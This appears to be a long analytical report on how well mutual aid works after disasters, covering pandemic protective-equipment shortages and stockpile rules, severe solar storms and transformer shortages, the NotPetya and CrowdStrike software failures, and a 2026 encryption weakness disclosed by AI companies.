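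The optimistic account is most accurate for ordinary masks in rich countries. American hospitals were still reusing N95 respirators at the end of 2020, and medical gloves remained scarce into 2021. Countries with less money or no factories waited longer for supplies. Even where the shortage lasted only two or three months, it coincided with the first wave, when nurses in New York and Lombardy treated patients in improvised gowns.

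The recovery also depended on conditions that might not exist in another global disaster. COVID-19 left factories, power stations and ports undamaged, so production could rise as soon as workers returned. China's first outbreak was also ending as those in Europe and North America began, so the largest producer could supply the rest of the world. Staggered outbreaks also allowed California to lend ventilators to New York. If China had locked down in April instead of February, Europe would have waited longer for masks.

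### Stockpile rules and the WHO pandemic agreement

Sheets concluded in 2020 that states need their own adequate stocks because the federal stockpile can't meet all their needs. Some governments have since made such stocks compulsory. Since April 2021, a California law has required hospitals to keep enough protective equipment for three months of normal use. If a pandemic raised use tenfold, that supply would last about nine days, which might still be long enough for a first delivery to arrive.

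Other rules are meant to keep factories open between emergencies. A 2021 US law requires several federal agencies to buy American-made protective equipment on contracts of at least two years. The European Commission adopted a stockpiling strategy in July 2025 to coordinate national reserves and expand shared ones. Domestic factories protect a country from foreign export bans, but they don't help its neighbours if it bans exports itself.

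The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is an attempt to prevent a repetition ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, manufacturers that sign up would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they are producing. They would donate at least half of that (10% of production), and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to health risk and need.

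Unlike mutual aid, this reserve would take a fixed share of output before anyone knows which countries will have something to spare. It would bind companies by contract, so it would not rely on governments' generosity during an outbreak. However, a government could still stop a shipment at the border, and the 20% target does not cover masks or gowns.

The agreement sets up a supply network to help countries find, buy and store this equipment, but its wording on national behaviour is weak. Governments "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed their expected needs, and they recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". Trade ministers of the G20 group of large economies used almost the same words on 30 March 2020, when restrictions were already spreading.

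None of this is in force, because the agreement cannot open for signature until governments agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them, according to the Global Health Centre's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security*. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what it should require of laboratories and genetic databases, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

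The annex missed its first deadline, in May 2026. In November, governments said they aimed to finish it for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If a pandemic began before then, governments could restrict exports under the same WTO exception as in 2020.

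## A severe solar storm: damaged transformers across several regions

A severe solar storm could disturb power grids on several continents within a day or two and could ruin large transformers, which take years to replace. COVID-19, by contrast, left factories and power lines intact, and its waves reached different places at different times. Nobody knows how many transformers a storm would ruin. Published estimates of the number of Americans who would lose power range from about 5 million to about 130 million.

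The usual benchmark for a severe solar storm is the Carrington event of September 1859, the largest on record. Telegraph operators reported electric shocks and fires during the storm. No storm of that size has hit a modern power grid, though one missed Earth in July 2012.

### How a solar eruption drives current through the ground

A severe solar storm follows a coronal mass ejection, an eruption of magnetised gas from the Sun's atmosphere. If the gas is heading for Earth, forecasters can give between 18 hours' and four days' warning. But they can estimate the storm's strength accurately only about half an hour before it begins, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The strength depends heavily on the direction of the gas's magnetic field, which satellites close to Earth can measure only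 when the gas reaches them.

If the storm's magnetic field points south, it links up with Earth's own field and lets energy in. This drives strong electric currents about 100 kilometres up in the atmosphere, where the northern lights appear. As these currents surge and shift, they change the magnetic field at ground level, which produces an electric field in the ground.

In *Summary of space weather worst-case environments*, Hapgood, Horne and Angling (2026) define Britain's worst case as a magnetic field change of 5,000 nanotesla in one minute, about a tenth of the country's normal field. They expect a burst of that size to last one to five minutes, with weaker bursts recurring for hours or days.

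The resulting electric field produces little voltage over a short distance, but the voltage adds up along a power line. For example, a hypothetical field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 1,000 volts. The transformers at each end are connected to the earth, so current can flow up from the ground through one, along the line and back to the ground through the other. If the whole loop has a resistance of 5 ohms, the current is 200 amperes, or about 67 in each of the line's three conductors. American reliability rules require owners to check a transformer for overheating at 75 amperes per conductor, according to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026).

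Local rock affects the electric field at the surface as much as distance from the pole does. Hard rock such as that of the Appalachians conducts electricity poorly, which makes the field stronger. In a survey of the north-eastern United States, the sites with the highest and lowest expected fields were both in Virginia.

### What the current does to a transformer

A transformer changes voltage using a steel core, whose magnetism alternates with the current, at 50 or 60 cycles a second. Currents from a solar storm take at least ten seconds to change direction, and often much longer. They therefore act on the transformer almost like direct current, pushing the core's magnetism steadily one way. During half of each cycle, this push adds to the normal magnetism until the steel can hold no more, which engineers call half-cycle saturation.

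Magnetism that the core cannot hold leaks into the windings and nearby metal parts and heats them, which ages or burns the insulation. A saturated transformer also draws current in large, distorted pulses. The pulses use up reactive power, which a grid needs to keep its voltage steady, and the distortion can make protective devices disconnect equipment that is working properly.

### Voltage collapse and burnt-out transformers

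These two effects lead to very different recoveries. When many transformers saturate at once, they can lower a whole region's voltage within minutes. In March 1989 a storm collapsed the grid of Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's utility, in about ninety seconds. More than six million people lost power, but most of the equipment survived and the outage lasted about nine hours. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites a total repair bill of only $13.2 million. After such a collapse, operators restart the grid with power from a neighbour or from plants that can start without outside electricity, as they did in Spain and Portugal.

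Burnt-out transformers can't be switched back on. The 1989 storm also damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The plant was out of action for about six weeks, and would have been out much longer if a cancelled nuclear project in Washington state had not had a suitable spare. Outside aid worked well because nobody else needed the spare.

A voltage collapse can protect transformers from heat. Once the power goes off, the alternating magnetic field in the core stops and so does most of the heating, even if the storm is still driving current through the line. A grid that keeps running through a long storm could therefore lose more equipment than one that collapses in the first few minutes. Operators can get the same protection by switching off the transformers most at risk, if the warning comes in time.

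Hapgood and colleagues warn that transformers which survive a storm may still age early and lose capacity over the following months or years. Their owners would have good reason to keep any spares during that time rather than send them to other regions.

### Why satellites, navigation and radio fail in the same storm

An active region on the Sun's surface can send out several kinds of disturbance, which affect more than the power grid. X-rays from a solar flare reach Earth in about eight minutes and black out high-frequency radio on the daylight side. Fast protons can follow within minutes or hours, and they upset or damage satellite electronics. The magnetised gas arrives last, causing ground currents and disrupting satellite signals.

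Hapgood and colleagues expect different systems to fail close together in time, but in no predictable order. Severe conditions would probably last about two weeks at most, the time a large active region takes to cross the side of the Sun facing Earth.

Protons and electrons age satellites' solar panels and circuits, in some cases by years in a single storm. Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits. The air there has become as much as 800% denser in past storms, and the effect can spread from the polar regions almost to the equator in three or four hours. During the storms of October 2003, the International Space Station was expected to drop about 200 metres in a day, compared with 45 metres on a calm day that month. When thousands of satellites move unexpectedly, operators lose track of some of them, and the risk of collisions rises.

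The same storm can also affect people who still have power. The National Audit Office lists weeks of disruption to air travel, false signals on railways, and possible trouble for mobile banking where it depends on satellite timing. Malfunctions in aircraft computers are a newer concern. In November 2025 airlines grounded about 6,000 aircraft for repairs after a computer malfunction made one lose altitude. The manufacturer blamed solar radiation, although cosmic radiation can cause the same fault.

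Emergency workers use high-frequency radio as a backup when telephone networks fail, so losing it during a disaster is serious. In September 2017, solar flares blacked out those frequencies for hours in the Caribbean while Hurricane Irma was crossing the islands and threatening the equipment that the radios were meant to back up.

Restarting the grid after a solar storm would take longer if the storm had also knocked out the grid's communications. Early findings from a British reassessment suggest that parts of the electricity system are less vulnerable to ground currents than officials had thought, but that the system is increasingly vulnerable to losing telephone and data services. Spanish operators had trouble with both services during the 2025 blackout.

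### How many people would lose power

The most alarming estimate came from a 2010 report by Metatech, a consultancy that studied the American grid for the government. Metatech simulated an extreme storm and found that it would put more than 300 of the country's largest transformers at risk of permanent damage and cut power to about 130 million people. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a storm like the Carrington event would put 20 to 40 million Americans at risk of an outage lasting from 16 days to one or two years, depending mainly on whether spare transformers were available.

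Several expert groups doubted that so much equipment would fail. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, wrote in 2011 that it found Metatech's worst case unconvincing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that voltage collapse was the most likely result of a severe storm. In that case, a storm might black out as many people as Metatech feared, but most would have power again within days.

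Oughton and colleagues at George Mason University and elsewhere have since built a more transparent model. They combined 39 years of storm records with surveys of the rock under the United States and a map of more than 10,000 substations. They calculated the current through each transformer, estimated its chance of failing, and assigned people and businesses to the nearest substation. In the published version, a storm of a strength that occurs once in 250 years on average cuts power to about 5 million people and 135,000 businesses, at a cost of $1.81 billion a day, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. In an earlier version, 5.7 million people lost power.

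The figure of five million customers is a lower bound in one respect, because the researchers counted failures at individual substations, mostly from overheating, and left out voltage collapse and failures that spread from one part of the grid to another. More customers than that lost power in Québec in 1989, though hardly any equipment burned out.

Other choices push the estimate up. The researchers assumed every site would experience its worst electric field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm. They also counted a substation as failed if its protective devices switched it off by mistake, a problem operators could fix in hours. When they compared their simulated currents with measurements from the Tennessee Valley in May 2024, the correlation ranged from 0.02 at the worst site to 0.70 at the best. The model is therefore better at showing which regions are vulnerable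 than at predicting what will happen to a particular transformer.

The British experts, Hapgood and colleagues, expect intense currents to cover a smaller area than Metatech did, although their worst case is about as strong. Metatech applied a disturbance of about 4,800 nanotesla a minute across a wide band of the northern United States. Hapgood and colleagues use 5,000, but report growing evidence that the most intense currents cover a few hundred kilometres at most. An area that size would include much of Britain but only a small part of North America.

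Several small patches can form in different places during one storm, so the disaster may still be large. In 1989 the strongest currents in Britain were probably at the eastern and western edges of southern England and Wales, not in the far north. A storm with ten bursts might damage ten separate areas over two days. But each burst is short, and a transformer's metal takes several minutes to heat up, so some bursts would do no lasting harm.

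The UK government plans for localised power cuts. In its worst-case scenario, some areas would lose power for up to a day because the system switched itself off, and others for months because of damaged transformers. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, estimated the total cost to the country at about £9 billion in 2022, though auditors call that figure uncertain.

| Estimate | People who lose power | Duration |
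|---|---|---|
| Metatech, extreme storm | About 130 million in the US | Possibly years in the worst-hit areas |
| Lloyd's (2013), Carrington-size storm | 20 to 40 million in the US | 16 days to 1–2 years |
| Oughton and colleagues, 1-in-250-year storm | About 5 million in the US | Not estimated |
| UK government worst case | Some local areas | Up to a day, or months where transformers fail |
| Québec in 1989, actual storm | Over 6 million | About 9 hours |

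### Why the cost estimates are so far apart

Economic estimates vary even more than the number of people affected. In an earlier study, Oughton and a different group of colleagues assumed four blackouts, affecting between 8% and 66% of Americans, rather than calculating which areas would lose power. They estimated losses of $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day. The later model gives a much lower figure mainly because far fewer people lose power in it, about 1.5% of the population.

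Duration matters just as much. If losses of $1.81 billion a day continued for a year, they would total about $660 billion, within Lloyd's 2013 range of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion. The two estimates disagree about how many people would lose power, but an outage affecting a quarter as many people as Lloyd's lower figure could still cause a similar loss if it lasted long enough. Daily losses would probably fall during the year as businesses moved and operators found ways to reroute power.

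Some researchers also count losses to trading partners. Verma and colleagues describe a European study in which a storm caused €9.3 billion in direct losses but at least €787 billion in losses worldwide. Another team assumed that the hardest-hit areas would lose a tenth of their electricity and wait a year for transformers, and calculated a global loss of $2.4 trillion to $3.4 trillion. About half of that loss fell on countries outside the affected zone, so places with working grids may also be less able to send aid.

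In a more recent Lloyd's scenario, global losses total $2.4 trillion over five years, including $755 billion in North America and $697 billion in Europe, according to Enlit's *Europe Energy Briefs*. Lloyd's puts the expected loss, weighted by the scenario's probability, at $17 billion, which implies a probability of about 0.7%.

Britain's official estimate is higher. In 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%, or about 1–6% a year. Hapgood and colleagues cite research that puts the chance of a storm as strong as the 1859 Carrington event at 3–12% per decade, or roughly 1.5–6% in five years. The two five-year ranges barely overlap. The British range is deliberately wide because it is a standard band from the national risk register, and "severe" may include storms somewhat weaker than the Carrington event.

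Storms much stronger than the Carrington event may be possible, according to a July 2026 study in *Nature* that Mathewson describes in *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms*. Tree rings and ice cores also record bursts of solar radiation far greater than any that satellites have measured. Such bursts would endanger satellites and aircraft, but the records don't show how strong the ground currents were.

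### What happened in May 2024

In May 2024 at least seven coronal mass ejections left the Sun within five days, and the storm that began on 10 May was the first since October 2003 to reach the top of the five-level international scale, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). People saw auroras far from the poles, and some systems that rely on satellites failed. *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids* reports that American farms lost an estimated $500 million when their satellite-guided machinery stopped working properly. One satellite about 500 kilometres up began losing around 180 metres of altitude a day instead of 38.

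Power grids withstood the storm well, and Hapgood and colleagues report no damage to Britain's. This is good evidence that a modern grid can handle a storm of that size, but they describe the storm as a "low" event for the top level. That level has no upper limit, so another storm in it could be several times as strong.

Researchers at the British Antarctic Survey consider the storm as a whole roughly a one-in-13-year event, according to Enlit. A few isolated peaks in the United States were rarer. Oughton and colleagues found that the strongest electric fields in the ground there reached about 12 volts per kilometre, between a 50-year and a 100-year level. They expect peaks of about 32 volts per kilometre in a 250-year storm.

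Operators also had little data on these currents during the storm. Britain's transmission network had four monitors to measure them, and its operators now plan to install over 100. The new monitors will help them identify which transformers are at risk before a stronger storm arrives.

### Would any regions be left to help?

In most of the published scenarios, much of the United States would still have power. Love, Bedrosian and colleagues found in *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (2026) that past storms did most of their harm to American power and telephone systems in the East and Midwest. A map in the US Geological Survey's *What a solar superstorm could mean* (2025) shows the same regions at greatest risk from a Carrington-size storm. Engineers and heavy-lifting crews could therefore come from the West and South, and roads would be in better condition than after a hurricane.

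Electricity would be harder to borrow, because the East and Midwest belong to one interconnected grid and only small links join it to the separate grids of Texas and the West. If the whole eastern grid collapsed, most of its operators would have to begin with black starts, as Portugal did. If only part of it collapsed, they could extend power from the part still running, and the outage would probably be much shorter.

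The United States buys most of its large transformers from abroad, and a severe storm could damage grids in Canada and northern Europe at the same time. Utilities there would order replacements from the same factories. South Korea, a major supplier, is closer to the magnetic equator and would probably escape serious damage. But its factories already have full order books, and governments might restrict exports as they did with masks in 2020.

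The loss of satellites would affect nearly the whole planet, while burnt-out transformers might affect only a few areas, each the size of a small country. A navigation satellite serves users around the world, so a farmer in Kenya and a pilot in Canada could lose the same signal, and neither country could lend the other a working satellite. A plan that assumes a solar storm does all its damage over the same area will overstate the help available for satellites and understate it for transformers.

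With preparation, operators could also reduce the area affected. Since 2003 Britain's National Grid has required new transformers to be highly resistant to these currents. Verma and colleagues tested another option for Virginia, temporarily cutting parts of the grid off from the rest to keep currents out. Only one of the three methods they tried was worth its cost in all twelve storm scenarios. It avoided losses of up to $9.69 million a day, while a 250-year storm would cost the state $230.6 million a day. But if a disconnected section fails, it can't use a neighbouring section's power to restart.

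### Replacing a large transformer

A utility with a suitable spare nearby can usually move and install it in three to four weeks. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that this takes one to two months if the spare is elsewhere in Britain. A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, so crews may have to reinforce bridges, close roads and bring in special cranes.

The heaviest units travel on purpose-built rail cars, and North America has only about three that are suitable. Three cars are plenty for one failure, but if 300 transformers each needed one and each round trip took two weeks, the last transformer would not arrive for nearly four years. In practice some would go by barge or road, but transport could still become the bottleneck even if the spares exist.

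Buying a new transformer takes much longer. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported waits of 5 to 16 months. By 2024 the wait for a large unit was 80 to 210 weeks, or about 18 months to four years, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president. The council heard from one American factory that a new customer would wait five years. The average wait across all power transformers had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks.

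Large transformers also cost roughly 40% more in 2024 than in 2020, after adjusting for inflation (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Data centres are lengthening the queue for them, because a large data centre needs its own substation and its developers order the same kinds of transformer that utilities want for repairs.

Much of the wait for a new transformer is time in the queue before building starts. After a disaster, American factories could serve damaged utilities first, and the government has legal powers to make them do so. This would help a great deal if ten transformers had failed. If 300 had failed, the damaged utilities would still have to wait for one another, and the order in which factories served them would matter more than their priority over other customers.

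Utilities could avoid the queue by keeping more spares, but each one costs millions of dollars and may sit unused for decades. GAO reported in *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023) that supply problems were utilities' most pressing concern, and that the cost of buying and moving transformers kept some from holding any spares. A spare must also match the transformer it replaces, because utilities order large transformers to their own specifications for voltage, dimensions and connections.

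### Schemes for sharing spares

American utilities have four main ways to share large transformers, described in a 2024 US Department of Energy report. The oldest, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), dates from 2006. Its members must sell a spare to any other member that loses a substation, but only after a terrorist attack for which the president has declared an emergency, so a solar storm would not qualify. Members have never used the program, and it adds no transformers to those they already own.

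SpareConnect covers more situations but doesn't oblige owners to share. It is a confidential directory that helps a utility find others with similar equipment and ask whether they would part with a spare. The two then negotiate privately. This saves time when only one utility needs a spare. During a widespread storm, the same owners might receive dozens of requests without knowing whether their own transformers would last the winter.

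RESTORE (Regional Equipment Sharing for Transmission Outage Restoration) has firmer rules. Members set aside particular spares and agree in advance to sell them to one another after a disaster, including a natural one. Because the program is regional, spares travel shorter distances, which is valuable when rail cars are scarce. However, nearby members are more likely to need the same spare after the same storm.

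Grid Assurance, a company that utilities pay to join, buys its own transformers and stores them in warehouses. These add to the national supply, and no utility can hold them back out of fear for its own grid. The company simulates disasters to decide how much to buy, aiming for a 98% chance of meeting its subscribers' needs.

A modest stock will easily meet that target if most disasters in the simulation damage one or two subscribers. A solar storm that damaged twenty subscribers might fall within the remaining 2%, and the target doesn't limit how large the shortage would then be. The shared reserve in the fifty-region example had the same weakness.

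If a storm destroys five or ten transformers, these schemes could shorten the outage from years to weeks, especially if Grid Assurance has the right types in stock. They would be far from enough for Metatech's 300. The US grid can lose some transformers without cutting customers off for long, because operators can reroute power or ration it by turning districts off in rotation. The grid can therefore manage with fewer spares than failed transformers, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many fewer.

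### Planning for outages beyond the reach of mutual aid

*Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, a 2018 study by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, defined a catastrophic outage partly as an event beyond modern experience that exhausts or exceeds what mutual aid can provide. Such an outage would last for weeks or months, cover several states, affect tens of millions of people, and disrupt services such as water, transport and health care. The study did not single out solar storms.

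Under the council's definition, whether an outage is catastrophic depends on how much help is available. Two hundred failed transformers might be manageable in a country with plenty of matching spares but catastrophic in one with a four-year wait for new ones. The wait for transformers has grown since 2018, so less damage could now cause an outage that meets the definition.

The council judged that existing plans and resources would not be enough for such an event. Among other things, it proposed community enclaves, where a town concentrates essential services and gives them their own power. A hospital, a water plant, a fuel depot and a food store might share a small local grid, for example. The enclave would have to last 30 to 45 days. Most residents would stay in their homes and come to it for what they needed.

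Concentrating services reduces how much help a town needs, which is useful whether or not help is coming. It also lets officials send scarce fuel and repair crews to a few sites instead of hundreds. But residents who cannot travel, or who depend on medical equipment at home, would need someone to come to them.

Storing enough fuel is a large task. A hospital drawing one megawatt from diesel generators would burn roughly 290,000 litres in 45 days, or nine tanker loads. American hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours. Solar panels and batteries could replace some of the diesel, and an enclave could cut its demand by closing parts of its buildings.

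Forty-five days is long enough for a crew to deliver and install a spare transformer, if there is a matching spare and a way to move it. Most grids can recover from a voltage collapse in a small fraction of that time. But a town waiting for a factory to build its transformer would run out of supplies more than a year before delivery, even at the shortest wait reported in 2024. By the time they ran out, the town would need rationed power by another route, regular fuel deliveries from outside, or somewhere for its residents to go.

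## NotPetya, CrowdStrike and shared encryption: software failures without a geographic boundary

Even a severe solar storm would leave some countries with working grids and engineers to spare. A software failure, by contrast, affects every machine running the faulty program, regardless of location.

A bank that keeps a second data centre 1,000 kilometres from its first is well protected against floods, fires and local power cuts. But if both centres run the same operating system and install the same updates, one bad update can stop both within minutes.

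Backups can be lost in the same way. Many firms keep two databases identical by copying every change from one to the other within seconds. If one machine burns, the other carries on with almost nothing missing. But if a clerk deletes a customer's account by mistake, the system deletes it from the second database too. A copy made last week and kept on a disconnected disk would be out of date but would still contain the account.

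### How NotPetya spread through Maersk

On 27 June 2017, attackers whom Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence released a destructive program called NotPetya. It imitated ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not recover the files. The attackers had taken control of the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by most companies doing business in Ukraine. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) puts the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

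The Danish shipping company A.P. Møller-Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a server due to move to the cloud. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said that an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged on to inventory that server the day before the attack, according to Computer Weekly. NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials and used them to reach other machines. Within seven minutes it had infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers, and few targets were left. Maersk had 574 offices in 130 countries, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

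Maersk's staff found backups of almost all its servers, between three and seven days old, but none for the domain controllers, which hold the directory of users and machines and determine who can log on to what. Without that directory, the other backups were of little use. Maersk had protected it by having about 150 domain controllers copy their data to one another, so that any of them could replace the rest, according to an account Bekker quotes in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare*.

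That arrangement would have survived fires in fifty offices, but not a program that wiped every controller it could reach. In the beta-factor model's terms, nearly all the risk came from a shared cause.

Andy Powell, who later became Maersk's head of security, said NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. The malware did not infect Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or main data storage. But Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that the index of the backups was on an infected server.

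### The copy that survived in Ghana or Lagos

One copy of the directory survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Accounts disagree about where it was.

The Ghana version comes from Andy Greenberg's WIRED article *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Bekker and Boing Boing both quote Greenberg, so they don't independently support it. In his account, the recovery team in Maidenhead, near London, called data centres around the world until it found an intact controller in Ghana. The Ghana office's internet connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes would have taken days, and none of its staff had a British visa. So one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to Heathrow.

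The Lagos version comes from Maersk's executives. Powell told it at a security conference in London in 2019, and Banks repeated it in 2025, adding that the power cut lasted 48 hours. In The Daily Swig's report of Powell's talk, the server itself flew first class from Lagos beside an employee.

The Lagos version has the stronger named source, because Banks ran the recovery. Powell joined Maersk the year after the attack and must have learned the story from others. Greenberg's account is more detailed, and since it also includes a handover in Nigeria, one version may be a simplified memory of the other. In both versions, the copy survived by luck, and distance hindered the recovery even though it hadn't stopped the attack.

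### Rebuilding Maersk in ten days

At Davos in January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Shepherd reports in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that Snabe would normally have expected the work to take six months. Powell said that restoring the directory alone took nine days, and that the target should be 24 hours.

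The ten-day figure probably describes the core of the network better than the whole company. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported that Maersk was taking online bookings again three days after the attack and had reopened its key applications by 3 July. But WIRED reports that most staff began to get their PCs back only after nearly two weeks, and that some of the recovery team worked day and night for close to two months.

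Much of this work was copying. Once technicians had a clean version of the company's software, they could put it on any number of machines, but somebody had to plug a USB drive into each one and click through the prompts. In Copenhagen, they lined up computers on the tables of the staff canteen, twenty at a time, and walked along the rows with the drives.

Maersk had a lot of outside help. According to WIRED, as many as 200 people from the consultancy Deloitte worked in Maidenhead alongside up to 400 Maersk staff. The company quickly prepared 2,000 new laptops, many from high-street shops. Staff whose internet phones had failed organised themselves on WhatsApp. Powell recalled that many customers' first response was to ask how they could help. Snabe thanked employees and partners, but did not name the partners.

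All of these helpers had working computers. NotPetya also struck other multinationals, including the drug maker Merck and FedEx's European delivery business, but most companies did not run M.E.Doc or have a network connected to a company that did. If NotPetya had also disabled Deloitte, WhatsApp and the shops' suppliers, Maersk would still have had its surviving disk, but far fewer people and machines to use it with. The company's trade volume fell by only about 20% during the rebuilding, because staff switched to doing the work by hand.

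### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

NotPetya was an attack, but an ordinary mistake can spread as widely. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that malware cannot easily switch it off, but a fault at that level can crash the whole computer.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new patterns for its Falcon security software to look for. The file made Falcon try to read a twenty-first item of data when it had been given only twenty, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included computers used for check-in, hospital records and emergency calls, because large organisations are the most likely to buy this kind of protection.

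Location mattered only because it determined the time of day. When CrowdStrike released the file, it was early afternoon in Sydney, where office PCs were on, and just after midnight in New York, where many were off. A PC that was off until CrowdStrike withdrew the file never received it, just as the controller in West Africa never received NotPetya.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. Most machines that had downloaded it crashed each time they restarted, usually before they could connect to the internet and fetch the correction. Some stayed on long enough to fetch it after repeated restarts, up to fifteen in all. For the rest, a technician had to start the machine in a special recovery mode, delete one file and restart it.

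Deleting the file took minutes, but getting to it could take much longer. Many companies encrypt their disks, so technicians first had to type a 48-digit recovery key for each encrypted machine. Some companies had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed. An Australian accounting firm turned its keys into barcodes so that staff could scan them instead of typing them. On 20 July, Microsoft published a tool that ran from a USB drive and automated part of the repair.

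By 25 July, CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows customers' machines were back online. This was much faster than replacing transformers, but slow given that a fix existed within an hour and a half.

### Why some companies took days longer

Companies finished repairs soonest if they had staff on site, recovery keys available and most of their machines in a few buildings. A technician could repair many virtual servers from one desk by attaching their disks to a healthy machine, while an airport display mounted high on a wall required someone with a ladder.

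American Airlines had mostly recovered by the next day, while Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and put the cost at $500 million. The disruption continued after the servers were repaired because the system that matches crews to flights could not process the backlog of changes. By then crews and aircraft were in the wrong cities.

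Delta blamed CrowdStrike. Microsoft's lawyer replied that Delta had not modernised its systems as its rivals had, and that it had turned down free help from Microsoft every day from 19 to 23 July. Delta rejected the criticism and said it had invested billions in its technology. Both companies were writing with a possible lawsuit in mind. Microsoft suggested that Delta may have refused because other suppliers ran its crew system. If so, even a large team of Microsoft engineers could have done little to fix that system, which was Delta's worst problem.

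Southwest and Alaska Airlines flew almost normally that weekend because their main systems did not depend on CrowdStrike. Using a different product protected them, as distance would in a hurricane, even though they shared airports with the affected airlines.

### When the repair can be copied

Repairing a power line in Ohio does not restore a broken one in Florida, and a transformer sent to one utility cannot go to another. But once one team has written a software fix, every affected organisation can have it at almost no cost. The break-even share therefore does not limit the supply of the fix itself, even if every region needs it.

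A failure in every region at once limits the labour available to install the correction on machines that cannot install it themselves. If each of the 8.5 million machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure had needed fifteen minutes of a technician's time, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 266,000 eight-hour days. The real figure is unknown, because some machines recovered on their own and some took far longer.

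Organisations that did not use CrowdStrike had plenty of technicians, but few of those technicians could have helped. An outside technician needs a building pass, an administrator's password and the recovery keys, and a company that hands these over is trusting a stranger with everything on its network. Companies were right to be cautious, because criminals began offering fake CrowdStrike repairs within hours of the outage. Outside technicians need their access settled in advance, as EMAC settles a visiting nurse's licence and insurance before a disaster.

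Staff also need to know which machines they have and which to restore first. A utility's line crew can see a fallen pole, but a visiting engineer cannot see that a staff schedule depends on a server in another city. Outside help with software is therefore most useful for work that is the same at every company, such as reinstalling PCs, and least useful for systems that only one company runs.

### What officials have confirmed about the 2026 encryption weakness

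In late 2026, organisations worldwide learned that they might share a weakness in their encryption. Most secure connections depend on a few public algorithms, which let two computers agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Banks, hospitals and power companies use the same algorithms because their systems have to communicate, so a serious flaw in one algorithm would affect all these organisations.

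Two separate discoveries became public within three days, and some early reports treated them as one. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies newer "post-quantum" algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Steven Bellovin joked in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the attack would require a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, assessed the work and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

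The other discovery is unpublished. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the findings did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms at once.

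Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected any use of the discovery to come from national security agencies, not ordinary criminals.

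### What outsiders have inferred

The engineer Filippo Valsorda thinks the discovery weakens 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of algorithms that secures much of the internet. His main evidence, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), is a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. The list includes those curves but not larger ones or RSA, an older algorithm. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies announced no advance in quantum hardware. Bellovin interprets the guidance similarly.

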